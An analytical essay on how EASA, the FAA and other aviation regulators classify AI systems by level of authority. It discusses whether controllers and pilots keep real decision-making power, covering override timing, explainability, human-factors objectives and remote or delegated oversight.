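According to 120magl's summary, the proposed specifications, prefixed DS.AI, apply to Level 1 and Level 2 systems. They exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and systems with a high safety impact that combine machine learning with other AI techniques. The applicant would rate the severity of each hazard from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), then combine severity with likelihood to determine an assurance level between AL2 and AL6.

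The most important specification for human agency is DS.AI.170, on human-centred design. The applicant would have to provide operational explainability, meaning understandable, relevant and timely information for the end user on how the system reached its result. The system would also have to support shared awareness of the situation, let tasks move between person and machine, and help people manage errors.

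These requirements come closer to ensuring effective ability than a rule that only required an override. The late proposal might pass on explanation, since it can give a clear reason for the turn. It should do badly on shared awareness if the controller cannot see that the turn sends the aircraft towards a third one. Whether an inspector could fail it for that depends on the means of compliance. "Support shared awareness" is testable if the applicant must measure what controllers notice in a simulator, but not if the applicant only has to describe the display.

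The blog's own example is a conflict assistant that controllers can override instantly, which would not help the controller who gets the late proposal.

Waller showed that EASA planned to keep most of the ethics objectives in some form, and apparently to move those on skills to human factors, alongside over-reliance. The move should help with skills, as it does with over-reliance, if EASA also makes the objectives testable. The shorter rulemaking wording in his other presentation contains only the Level 2 requirements on manipulation and social acceptability, a general ethics assessment, and a requirement on unfair bias in the data and the trained models. It omits personal data and the environment, which each had an objective in the concept paper, though general EU law already protects personal data.

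The proposal also excludes some AI tools that matter for human agency because they check other work without a person independently checking the tools themselves. EASA later described a related principle for tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if people rely on the output without that verification.

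This gives companies a reason to claim that a person checks everything. Suppose a maintenance firm uses AI to find cracks in photographs of engine parts, and an engineer confirms 300 results a day. If she examines each photograph before seeing the AI's result, the firm has a fair case for lighter treatment. If she looks only at the marked areas and clicks "confirm", she will miss whatever the tool missed. The rule is sound only if the authority tests the engineer's checking as well as the tool, so over-reliance is a matter for technical approval as well as ethics.

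### What pilots and industry said

*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, and 120magl gave 10 February 2026 as its last day. But it ran longer than that, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March. On 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments.

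The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, set out its position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. It wants human operators to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers AI systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions.

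The ECA disagrees with the proposal's scope as well as its details. Level 2 systems can act automatically, so a rule allowing them gives AI some operational authority. The ECA could accept the conflict tool but would presumably reject a version that sent the turn instruction unless the controller objected.

EASA defended the proposal in the same article, saying that the framework classifies systems by their level of authority, initially limits how critical they can be, and forbids learning in service. These measures reduce the harm a Level 2 system could do, but they do not address the ECA's objection, which is about who makes decisions.

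The dispute may have little practical effect for some years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035. He advised training organisations to focus on Level 1 for now. If approvals do take that long, EASA has time to test its Level 2 requirements before anyone depends on them, but forecasts about AI that far ahead deserve little confidence.

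The ECA's other main concern was data. It wants protection against commercial or punitive use of the data pilots generate, and it wants their collective consent before anyone uses it. This partly conflicts with the criteria, because to find out whether people have begun to over-rely on a tool, an organisation has to record how often they accept its proposals, how long they take and which errors they miss. Pilots who expected their employer to use those records against them might reject sound proposals to look attentive. An airline could avoid this by giving the analysis to a protected safety team that reports patterns but not names.

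The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, was more approving. It described the requirements as high-level, not tied to any particular technology, and meant to make AI systems meet safety expectations "by design". General wording lasts longer as technology changes, but it leaves more of the test to be defined by the means of compliance and the second proposal.

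### The United States, the United Kingdom and ICAO

The US government has stated a policy of keeping controllers in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in September 2026 that AI would enter American airspace in "a slow roll", giving controllers information but not making operational decisions independently (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*). Duffy did not define a test for whether controllers are in charge, such as how much time a controller must have or how often she must catch an error.

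Even Duffy's main example, using AI to help find routes around or through bad weather, is less clear than the policy. A recommended route is a proposed decision, unlike a storm map, which only gives information, and controllers could over-rely on it just as they could on the conflict tool. Still, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can give the policy some force without a new rule. Because it runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, it can write requirements for human control into its contracts with suppliers.

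The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is also a plan, not a regulation. One of its principles is to avoid treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. The principle does not address whether those people have the time and information to decide.

The US has a binding and testable requirement for some cockpit equipment, whether or not it uses AI. Section 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations covers the systems that crews use on large aeroplanes. These systems must behave predictably and unambiguously, and their design must let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Manufacturers can test this with pilots in a simulator. EASA has a nearly identical specification for large aeroplanes, and neither rule covers air traffic controllers' screens. In both places, the law therefore protects part of a pilot's agency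 more firmly than the new AI policies do.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority has taken up EASA's approach through a special condition, an extra requirement that a regulator sets when its ordinary specifications do not cover a new feature. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is based on the premise that the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. An applicant must meet a special condition once it is part of a project's certification requirements, so it has more force than a concept paper.

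But the UK text describes an older version of EASA's framework, which had explainability as a building block where EASA now has human factors. It mentions end users' trust as a challenge. As the late proposal shows, human agency involves more than trust and explanation, so the special condition is binding but rests on a narrower idea of what the person needs.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, can adopt standards, and its member states must follow them or formally notify it that they do not. International work on AI is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, EASA asked the Asian and Pacific authorities to recognise the importance of a human-centred approach, but said it did not expect them to copy a single regulatory model. It suggested questions for them to ask applicants, including how the system handles override and who remains responsible for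 a decision under advanced automation. An authority that used these questions would still have to decide which answers to accept.

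## How much authority can a system hold while a person still decides?

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much of a decision stays with the person using them. An applicant has to choose a level early in the project and justify it under objective CL-01, because the level helps determine which other objectives apply. EASA based the levels on what industry expected to build, starting with tools that assist people, then systems that share the work, and finally machines that largely run by themselves.

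### Four tests and seven levels

An assessor can find a system's level by asking, in order, whether a person interacts with the system, who makes the decision, who carries it out, and whether the person can override the system at any time.

A system is at Level 0 if nobody interacts with it and its output has no link to a decision. It is at Level 1 if the person makes the decision and carries it out. A system that makes decisions or carries them out is at Level 2 if the person can step in at any time, and at Level 3 if the person can step in only when safety requires it, or not at all.

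| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | The conflict tool at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Not stated | Searches stored radar data for faulty sensors |
| 1A, augmentation | Helps the person gather or analyse information | Full | Highlights the converging pair and predicts their paths |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose an action | Full | Proposes a right turn, which the controller can give or ignore |
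| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Sends the turn to the aircraft once the controller selects it |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | Resolves conflicts between cruising aircraft while the controller handles those climbing or descending |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it after an alert | Limited | Runs the sector and alerts a controller when it cannot find a safe solution |
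| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | Runs the sector with no controller |

The case is not far-fetched. Waller lists conflict detection and resolution among the concrete uses of AI in air traffic management.

Level 0 is missing from the 2024 concept paper but appears in EASA's September 2026 description of the scale. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* separates Level 0 from Level 1 only by whether a system interacts directly with an end user, while EASA's description also requires that a Level 0 system have no link to decision-making. The difference matters for a model that merges radar returns into the tracks on a controller's screen. The controller never interacts with the model, but all her decisions depend on it. EASA's wording keeps this model out of Level 0, which seems right.

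A system moves from 1A to 1B when it starts helping the person select a course of action. It can present only some of the possible options, or a single one, such as a radio frequency, for the person to accept or amend. Ryan describes a cockpit system, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, that is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, as 1B requires.

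EASA classifies the whole system by the high-level task it shares with the end user, not by each function inside it. The conflict tool may match radar returns to flights thousands of times an hour, but this doesn't put it at Level 3, because nobody expects a controller to supervise the matching. If several levels fit, the highest applies, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher one.

The level also stays the same throughout operation. A tool that can send turns by itself is still at Level 2 when the controller uses it only to predict paths. The level describes the most a system can do, so the controller needs another way to tell what it is currently doing.

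### Where the controller stops deciding

At Level 1B, the controller chooses the turn and speaks the instruction. In the 2A version in the table, she still chooses the turn, but the software transmits the instruction. She loses little authority, though she no longer has the few seconds of speaking the instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it, when either of them might notice a mistake.

Level 2A also covers systems that take decisions automatically, provided the end user can monitor and override them. EASA's example is an automatic landing. At decision height, where the crew must either continue or climb away, the system continues the landing, but the pilot can still go around. The controller's equivalent is the version of the tool that sends the turn unless she objects within ten seconds. The tool decides which way the aircraft turns, and she can only stop it or replace its choice.

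At Level 2A, the controller can stop deciding individual turns and EASA still considers her to have full authority, because she can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. But EASA also defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval, and a tool that acts when she doesn't respond has some of that ability.

By that definition, the ten-second version looks more like 2B. But 2B systems are supposed to share an understanding of the situation with the person and redistribute tasks as they go, and this one does neither. The rule for doubtful cases would move it up to 2B, and its developer would then face requirements for collaboration that the product isn't designed to provide. EASA could avoid this by dividing 2A according to whether the person approves an action beforehand or can only object to it.

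The boundary between 1B and 2A has a similar problem. EASA's overview and detailed guidance both say that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but a note in the guidance allows automatic action at that level and calls it irrelevant to the classification. The same guidance puts a system at 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action the person has chosen. If the controller clicks "accept" and the software transmits the turn instruction, the note would allow 1B, but the 2A rule would put the system at 2A. The applicant should choose 2A, which also brings the tool under the planned ban on manipulation at Level 2.

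At 2B, the controller has given up a class of decisions. She can still intervene in a conflict between two cruising aircraft, but the tool will normally have resolved it before she has formed a view. At 3A, she makes only the decisions the tool refers to her and those she takes back after an alert, and at 3B there is no controller.

### Cooperation, collaboration and a shared descent

EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the end user achieve their own goal, following a division of tasks set in advance and reporting what it has done. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal, work out a solution together and can change both the strategy and the division of tasks in real time. This requires much more communication than cooperation does. In EASA's example, a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew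 discusses changes of plan with the pilot in ordinary language.

EASA uses a descent as an example of collaboration. The shared goal is to manage the flight profile, and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system is responsible for speed, which it controls with the throttles and airbrakes. The pilot is responsible for attitude, the angle at which the aircraft flies, and for trim, which holds that attitude without constant pressure on the controls.

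These tasks are assigned separately but affect each other in flight. If the pilot lowers the nose to descend faster, the aircraft speeds up and the system has to reduce thrust. Once the engines are at idle, the system can hold the speed only with the airbrakes. If it needs full airbrake, the pilot should raise the nose a little, but will know this only if the system shows that it is close to its limit. Collaboration therefore depends on both working from the same picture of the situation, which EASA calls shared situation awareness. EASA notes that a machine has a representation of the situation but no awareness of it, and keeps the term for ease of reading.

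In the same example, EASA writes that the pilot "does not interfere" with the throttles, although it makes the ability to intervene a strong prerequisite for Level 2. The two statements are compatible if leaving the throttles alone is the normal division of work and intervening means changing that division. EASA's rules allow a task to belong to the person or the system, but never to both at once. A pilot who pushes the throttles forward is therefore taking back the whole task of managing speed, and the system has to release it. If the system still held that task, it could close the throttles again, and the pilot would have no override.

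In EASA's terms, the **allocation scheme** is the full set of tasks that can be assigned to either the person or the system, and the **allocation pattern** is the set that the system holds at a particular time. For a system that manages altitude, the scheme might include moving the horizontal surfaces and flaps, setting the thrust and engaging the autopilot, but no functions unrelated to altitude. Its pattern might be limited to monitoring and managing speed in cruise, but include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed in the initial climb.

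The scheme is fixed throughout Level 2, but the pattern, meaning how tasks are divided between the pilot and the system, is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. This makes 2B much harder to check. Suppose six tasks could each go to the pilot or the system, giving 64 (2⁶) possible patterns. A 2A system might use three of them, and the applicant could test each one with pilots. A 2B system that could use all 64 would have 4,032 possible changes from one pattern to another. A sensible designer would rule out most of these changes, but the applicant would still need evidence about the remaining changes as well as the patterns.

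The changes may well be the riskier part. In the controller's sector, the 2B tool might hand back all conflicts between cruising aircraft when a thunderstorm makes its predictions unreliable. That would be the right response, and the approved scheme would allow it. But she would receive several unresolved conflicts at once, in bad weather, without having followed how they developed. She can decide what to do about them only if the handover comes early enough for her to understand the situation.

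### Advice that nobody refuses

The levels rank systems by authority, which is not the same as influence. Suppose a 1B conflict tool proposes 200 turns in a week, and the controllers accept all of them, most within two seconds. Suppose also that a 2A tool automatically sends speed instructions to space out arriving aircraft, while a controller with plenty of time watches each one and changes about one in ten. The 1B tool has less authority, but it probably determines more of what happens in its sector.

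Acceptance rates alone cannot show how many decisions the tool is making, so it would help to know what the controllers would have done without it. In a simulator, they could mark their own solution to each conflict before seeing the tool's. If the two matched in 180 of 200 cases and the controllers switched to the tool's solution in the other 20, the tool changed one decision in ten. If they had no solution of their own in most cases, the tool was making most of the decisions.

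EASA still has good reason to classify by authority. The applicant can establish a system's authority from the design before anyone uses it, while its influence varies between people and may grow over the years. Authority also affects the consequences of a fault. A faulty advisory system cannot turn an aircraft unless a person acts, even if carelessly, but a faulty 2A system can send an instruction while the controller is looking elsewhere.

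A low AI level does not prove that the person decides. EASA adjusts its objectives to the AI level, so a system that only advises can face lighter requirements than one that acts, even if automation bias leads people to follow its advice almost as they would an order. A regulator could keep the classification and still require evidence of how much a 1B system's advice influences decisions whenever people have little time to examine that advice.

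### An override with no time to use it

A system stays at Level 2 only while the end user can intervene. Suppose the controller needs 5 seconds to notice the proposed turn, 25 to find an alternative, and 10 to give the instruction and hear it repeated, and the aircraft needs another 20 to turn far enough. Overriding the proposal then takes 60 seconds. If the proposal appears when the aircraft are 40 miles apart, she has 140 seconds, which is enough. In the late version of the conflict, the aircraft are 15 miles apart and she has 40 seconds, so she can't override it in time.

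If the tool sends the turn by itself, the late version has an override button, but the person doesn't have time to use it. EASA's text supports treating this version as something other than Level 2, because it says the end user has a "capability" to monitor and an "ability" to intervene, and a person who cannot finish in time has neither. An applicant could counter that the level reflects the system's design, which includes an override, and that workload on a particular day is a staffing matter.

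The European Commission has rejected a similar argument in its draft guidelines on the AI Act. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, under the draft guidelines a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the system and its effects if that person cannot overturn the output. The guidelines do not govern EASA's levels, but by the same reasoning, a system should not receive a milder classification because it includes a person who cannot change the result.

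This rule is fairer if it requires only that the end user can normally intervene in time across the conditions the applicant has declared, including busy and abnormal ones. A strict version would go too far, making every automatic landing Level 3 because no pilot can usefully override one in the last second before touchdown. The conflict tool would fail the fairer version if late proposals appeared in every busy hour, but would pass if they were extremely rare and had some other safeguard, such as an independent collision warning.

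The number of decisions matters as well as the time for each. If the controller needs a minute to check one automatic resolution, checking 20 an hour takes a third of her time. Checking 60 an hour takes all of it and leaves none for her other flights. Level 2 requires her to oversee every resolution, which she cannot do at that rate, even though she could override any one of them.

An applicant has a strong motive to overlook an unusable override. Issue 2 of the concept paper contains no objectives for Level 3, and the first proposed rules stop at Level 2, so admitting the problem would leave the product without a route to approval under either. EASA's guidance calls for "adequate justifications" but does not mention time. Authorities should therefore ask for timing evidence before they accept a Level 2 classification.

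### Oversight by alert or by another system

At Level 3, EASA no longer expects the person to be able to intervene in everything. In its 2024 description of Level 3A, a person supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The person has authority only when safety or security requires it, although the concept of operations may let them return to partial or full authority afterwards. At Level 3B, no end user takes part.

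The third issue of EASA's concept paper, which EASA still lists as a proposal, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In **remote oversight**, a person responds to alerts, while in **delegated oversight**, an independent "operational oversight system" takes that person's place. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA intends both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

One argument that AI systems can satisfy the human agency criterion starts with human oversight of their design. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Guillaume Soudain, who wrote the 2024 concept paper, said that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level. "None of these cases will fully escape human oversight," he added. People would choose what the system may do, test it and approve it, and could withdraw it from service.

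People can also oversee a system in service without judging each of its decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an example from air traffic control. Experienced controllers, such as supervisors, continually test the AI's performance, look for errors that recur across sectors, and decide in which situations to use it. Engineers trace the causes of the problems controllers report. People could oversee a Level 3 system in all of these ways.

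Technical oversight also has practical advantages. One person cannot watch twenty drones closely, but an alert directs their attention to the drone that needs it. A technical overseer doesn't get bored, and it can react within a second to something a controller would need half a minute to understand.

The first objection is that, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes, Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", and an operational oversight system is not one. The people who approved the design cannot disregard a particular output, because they finished their work long before it appeared. Supervisors who study patterns of error learn of a bad turn only afterwards. The European Cockpit Association wants people to be the sole decision-makers, so it could hardly accept either form of oversight.

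Remote oversight also depends on the alert. If the system fails to detect the third aircraft, it will not raise an alert, and the person will not know there is a decision to make. An independent monitor would reduce this risk, but not the risk that the alert comes too late.

The value of delegated oversight depends on how independent the overseer's errors are from the main system's. Suppose each misses one dangerous conflict in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same conflict one time in 10,000. If the overseer uses the same radar feed and misses half of the conflicts that the main system misses, both will miss one in 200. Building the overseer to imitate a human does not reduce this overlap, but giving it different sensors and methods would.

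Remote oversight can reasonably count as human oversight if the person has enough time and information after the alert. The applicant can test whether they do. Delegated oversight is harder to defend as human oversight. It may be an excellent safety measure, and for some operations safer than a tired person, but nobody can judge the decision when the system makes it. An authority that accepts delegated oversight would do better to say that it has approved removing the human decision, and explain why.

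Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), asks how an air taxi with no pilot on board would have the authority to change its route if circumstances changed in flight. Yi argues that regulators must define the authority such machines operate under, as well as certify them. EASA accepts part of this point. It holds the end user accountable at Level 2 and says that accountability at Level 3 will need to be considered separately.

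### The FAA's categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies tasks, whereas EASA classifies systems. The FAA argues that broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" do not help in setting requirements, since one aircraft may automate many tasks to different degrees. The framework covers all automation in aircraft, with or without AI, but not air traffic controllers' equipment. The FAA offers it as a basis for discussion, not as a rule.

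| FAA category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot perform the task? | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes | 1A or 1B |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2A or 2B |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes | None; closest to 3A |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No | 3B |

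The matches between the two schemes are approximate, as the shared descent shows. EASA classifies the whole arrangement as 2B. Under the FAA's scheme, a designer would have to say whether the pilot must watch the system's control of speed. If so, the task is supervised, and the pilot needs to be able to recognise poor performance and correct it or take over. If not, the task is alternative. EASA says the pilot does not interfere with the throttles, but that does not settle whether the pilot must watch the system.

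With alternative automation, the pilot does not have to watch the system while it runs, but keeps the means to do the task and does it in conditions the automation cannot handle. The pilot's main decision may be when to rely on the automation. EASA's scale has no good equivalent to this, since its level 3A also relieves the person of constant monitoring but is built around alerts and emergencies.

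The FAA gives more weight to time. It warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot must predict what the systems will do "with sufficient time to intervene if required". A pilot might be able to supervise any one of five automated tasks but not all five together, just as the controller can check any single resolution but not sixty an hour. The designer must also ensure that a qualified pilot can perform the role the design assigns. The tool that makes the late proposal would not meet this requirement if the FAA applied it.

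The two agencies also disagree about language. The FAA tells designers to avoid terms such as "teaming" and "assistant", because treating automation as a person can mislead people about its capabilities. EASA uses "teaming" for Level 2 and "assistance" for Level 1. The FAA's objection is strongest at Level 2B, where a virtual co-pilot that talks like a colleague may lead the pilot to expect a colleague's judgement. Such terms are hard to avoid, though, and the FAA itself has an "assistive" category.

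Under the FAA's framework, automation that performs a task autonomously must reliably find and carry out the right behaviour in all possible operating conditions, since nobody can intervene. The FAA also acknowledges that aircraft sometimes meet conditions that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw, and that pilots have traditionally managed them. No applicant could prove good behaviour in conditions that nobody has thought of, so in practice a regulator would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept for each task.

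The FAA lists autonomous control among the ways to make a pilot's job simpler. If a system balanced the fuel between tanks without supervision, the pilot would have one less thing to monitor and more attention for deciding whether to divert. Giving up authority over a small task can protect a person's ability to make larger decisions. But if the fuel system developed a fault its designers had not anticipated, the pilot would have no way to take the task back.

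## What must a system show and allow so that a person can decide?

Two groups of objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper relate to whether a person can decide in practice. EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability, and HF-01 to HF-34 cover how the person and the system share work, communicate, and handle errors and failures.

EASA considers existing guidance on interface design sufficient at Level 1A. Its explainability objectives begin at Level 1B, and its human factors objectives at Level 2. A tool that only proposes a turn to resolve a conflict is at Level 1B, so it would have to explain the turn but would not have to meet the human factors objectives. In a cockpit, the existing specification on crew interfaces would cover much of what those objectives address, but for controllers' equipment EASA can only refer developers to industry guidance.

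### What an explanation has to contain

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out how much explanation each output needs. That depends partly on the audience, which EASA says may include room supervisors and maintenance engineers. A controller needs the reason for one proposed turn, while a supervisor deciding whether to keep the tool running would learn more from a pattern of rejected proposals.

EXP-11 calls for explanations in a clear and unambiguous form. The end user should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it. "4 miles apart in 2 minutes" should meet this requirement, but "Conflict score 0.87" probably would not.

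EXP-12 is the most important of the group. An explanation is relevant only if the person can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content:

- the goal of the decision or action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the reasoning in this case, such as the weight of each factor
- the circumstances the system took into account
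- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data

For the conflict tool, the last item might show that the proposal used radar and flight plans but no weather data. A controller who can see a storm on another screen would have a specific reason to doubt the turn. If the tool's stated reason is "This turn gives the greatest separation", she can't assess it without seeing the separation for the other turns and which aircraft the tool counted.

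EXP-17 also requires the explanation to be valid, but EASA offers no means of compliance for it. This omission is serious because an explanation of a complex model is usually a simplified account of what the model did. For this reason, Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, doubts that such explanations can ever be completely trustworthy.

### How much detail, and when

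Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the amount of detail in an explanation according to the task, the situation, the end user's expertise and their general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and everyone needs less in an emergency. EASA recognises that a long explanation takes mental effort to process, while a terse one may leave the person without understanding.

It would be safer to give more detail when a conflict is unusual or a mistake would be hard to reverse than to base the amount of detail on how much a person trusts the system. EASA reasons that people who trust the system may accept fewer details, while people who don't may want more before they accept its decision. But a designer who followed that reasoning would give the least information to the person most likely to miss an error.

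EXP-14 lets end users adjust the level of detail where the product allows customisation. The designer can also set a default, or the system can adapt the detail to the situation within fixed limits.

EXP-15 covers when explanations appear, and EXP-16 lets the end user ask for an explanation or more detail. For EASA, explanation starts in training. A controller who has learned how the tool works can often work out the reason for a proposal herself, which EASA calls latent explainability. In operation, information should come before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should notify the crew before doing so, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. Information on long-term strategy can come during the action. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can wait until afterwards, since EASA sees no benefit in giving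 it at the time.

A designer can calculate how early the conflict tool must show its proposal. In the earlier example, the controller needed 60 seconds to replace a bad proposal with a turn of her own. If reading the explanation takes another 15, she needs 75 seconds. The aircraft close at a quarter of a mile per second and must stay 5 miles apart, so the proposal has to appear while they are still about 24 miles apart. If it appears at 40 miles, she has about a minute to spare, but at 15 miles she has no time to read the explanation. EXP-15 regulates the timing of the explanation, but no explainability objective sets how early the advice itself must arrive.

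### When the system reaches its limits

EASA expects developers to monitor a system's operating limits and the confidence in its output. Under EXP-18, training and instructions must include procedures for handling the results of this monitoring. Under EXP-19, information about unsafe operating conditions must reach the end user in time for corrective action.

EXP-18 matters because a warning is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to respond to it. If thunderstorms make the tool's predictions unreliable and it shows only "outside operating limits", the controller has to guess whether all its proposals are suspect. A better message would name the affected flights and, under her procedure, she would then separate those by hand. Likewise, a confidence figure of 90% is of little use unless she knows whether to use the proposal, check it or discard it.

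Monitoring the model's inputs and confidence would not catch every failure. HAIKU, a European research project, built prototype AI assistants for aviation, including one that orders arrivals and departures at a single-runway airport. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) considered what would happen if the connection between this assistant and the controller's screen failed. The screen would keep showing the old sequence, and the controller would not learn of any change, even though the model could be working perfectly within its limits. They concluded that the controller must always be able to see the status of the system and its connection.

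### When the person and the system disagree

The first teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-03, cover shared situation awareness. The system should use its own representation of the situation to reinforce the end user's awareness, and change that representation when the end user asks. A pilot who has just heard that a runway is closed could correct a system that still treats it as open. EASA doesn't discuss what should happen when the pilot's correction is wrong.

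HF-04 covers cross-checks. Where procedures call for a second person to validate a decision, the system should ask the end user to validate the system's decision. The design must let the user intervene in time, given how much information they have to take in and how critical the action is. The late proposal fails this condition, but HF-04 does not apply to tools that only give advice. EASA could close the gap by extending this one requirement to such tools.

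Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, another of EASA's examples, displays its planned route, and the aircraft moves only after the crew confirm it. The system has no such cross-check when it reads the taxi clearance back to ground control, so the crew can only correct the readback afterwards. Controllers use readbacks to check whether the crew heard them correctly, but an automatic readback shows only what the software recognised.

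Four objectives allow the system to challenge the person:

- **HF-05:** in complex normal situations, it should recognise a poor strategy, propose a better one with reasons, and act on a rejection.
- **HF-06:** in complex abnormal situations, it should give the diagnosis, root cause, remedy and likely consequences, and take account of the person's arguments.
- **HF-07:** in time-critical situations, it should detect poor decision-making, alert the person and help.
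- **HF-08:** it should be able to propose alternatives and support its positions.

EASA wants these challenges because people under stress can fixate on one solution and stop considering others. A system that points out an alternative can then give the person more options to choose from.

HF-07 is the hardest to apply. EASA accepts that a decision can be judged only on the information the person had, but the person may have information that the system lacks. If a pilot has just told the controller that he is about to climb, she may be right to delay a turn that the tool classes as urgent. An alert would then take up her time and attention. EASA suggests voice stress as one sign of a hurried decision, but people often make good decisions when their voices are strained.

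Under HF-09, the division of tasks can change during the operation. A pilot might give the system the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask it to do a single check. The system may also change the division itself. EASA wants the person to stay informed and able to react, but does not require approval beforehand. The pilot has a clearer veto over how the system communicates. Before switching from speech to a display, the system should initially propose the change and let the end user override it.

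### Speech, errors and failures

Spoken interaction adds ways for a system to miss or misunderstand a person's decision. Under HF-10 to HF-13, the system should acknowledge what the end user intends, and detect and resolve misunderstandings. HF-14 prohibits it from interfering with other conversations, although it may interrupt with an urgent message. HF-15 has it tell users about its capabilities and limitations, because people can expect too much of a system that talks like a person. If a system recognizes gestures, HF-18 requires it to ignore unintentional ones, so that an accidental hand movement isn't taken as consent.

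Under HF-21, end users can switch natural speech off, but EASA requires that the information still reach them some other way. HF-16 covers the alternative, which is fixed phrases like those pilots and controllers already use on the radio. These reduce misunderstandings, but people have to remember them.

The error management objectives, HF-26 to HF-30, deal with mistakes that AI may make more common. A person may follow a wrong output, or leave a task undone because they believe the system is handling it. EASA also expects accidental inputs to matter more, because people will have more outputs to acknowledge and approve. HF-27 therefore calls for a clear display of who is handling each task, and HF-29 for a chance to detect an error, for example by checking an input before the system acts on it. Developers should use extra confirmation steps sparingly, because a controller who has to confirm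 everything twice will soon do so without looking.

Under HF-31 to HF-33, a system that fails should diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help carry it out. In EASA's example, the last step happens only after the person confirms. HF-34 adds that end users should know the system keeps failure logs. The person still decides on the repair, but needs another source to check the diagnosis against because it comes from the system that has just failed.

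### Proxima on the way to Frankfurt

When EASA wrote the guidance, it found no compelling Level 2 product outside research to use as an example, so it invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. In the example, the aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt at about 10,000 feet when its automated flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to fly the approach and landing by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and can start a conversation, operate aircraft systems and talk to air traffic control.

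Under EASA's objectives, the conversation could go as follows, though EASA doesn't specify the dialogue. Proxima tells the pilot what has failed and that he must now fly manually. It proposes a delay to prepare for the approach, and states how much extra time and fuel this would take. The pilot refuses, so Proxima drops the idea and supports the approach he has chosen. He hands over the radio and the navigation inputs, and a display confirms the new division of work. While he listens to the controller, Proxima shows him the next altitude on a screen instead of speaking. Before lowering the landing gear, it tells him and gives him time to stop it.

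So far the pilot has made every important decision and has had more attention for flying. An approach that is going wrong is a harder case. Suppose his airline requires him to abandon the landing unless speed and descent are stable at 1,000 feet, and the aircraft is too fast while descending at 750 feet a minute. A warning at 1,500 feet gives him 40 seconds to slow down or prepare to climb away, while a warning at 1,100 feet gives him only 8 seconds.

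Earlier warnings give the pilot more time but will more often be wrong, since many aircraft that are slightly fast at 1,500 feet are stable by 1,000. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from another European project, examines a similar assistant for two-pilot crews. It lists nuisance alerts and unnecessary go-arounds as risks if the limits are too strict. If the assistant fails to predict an unstable approach, the crew may believe that the approach is safe.

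It is unclear whether Proxima could abandon the landing by itself. EASA says the pilot can override Proxima's decisions, but also has it "intervene where appropriate" to manage the flight path. EASA accepts that Level 2B partly reduces the captain's authority for certain tasks, but does not list whether the captain or the system prevails in each. A real applicant should have to provide that list, because a pilot close to the ground has no time to discover that the system is flying a different plan.

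Proxima can also adapt its support to the pilot's condition, which it estimates from cameras, eye movements, grip, skin conductance and possibly brain activity. But a tight grip could mean that the pilot is overloaded, or just that he is flying by hand in rough air. If Proxima misread him and took over a task, he would lose it without having decided to give it up. It should normally ask before taking over, unless the pilot no longer responds.

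### When an explanation only persuades

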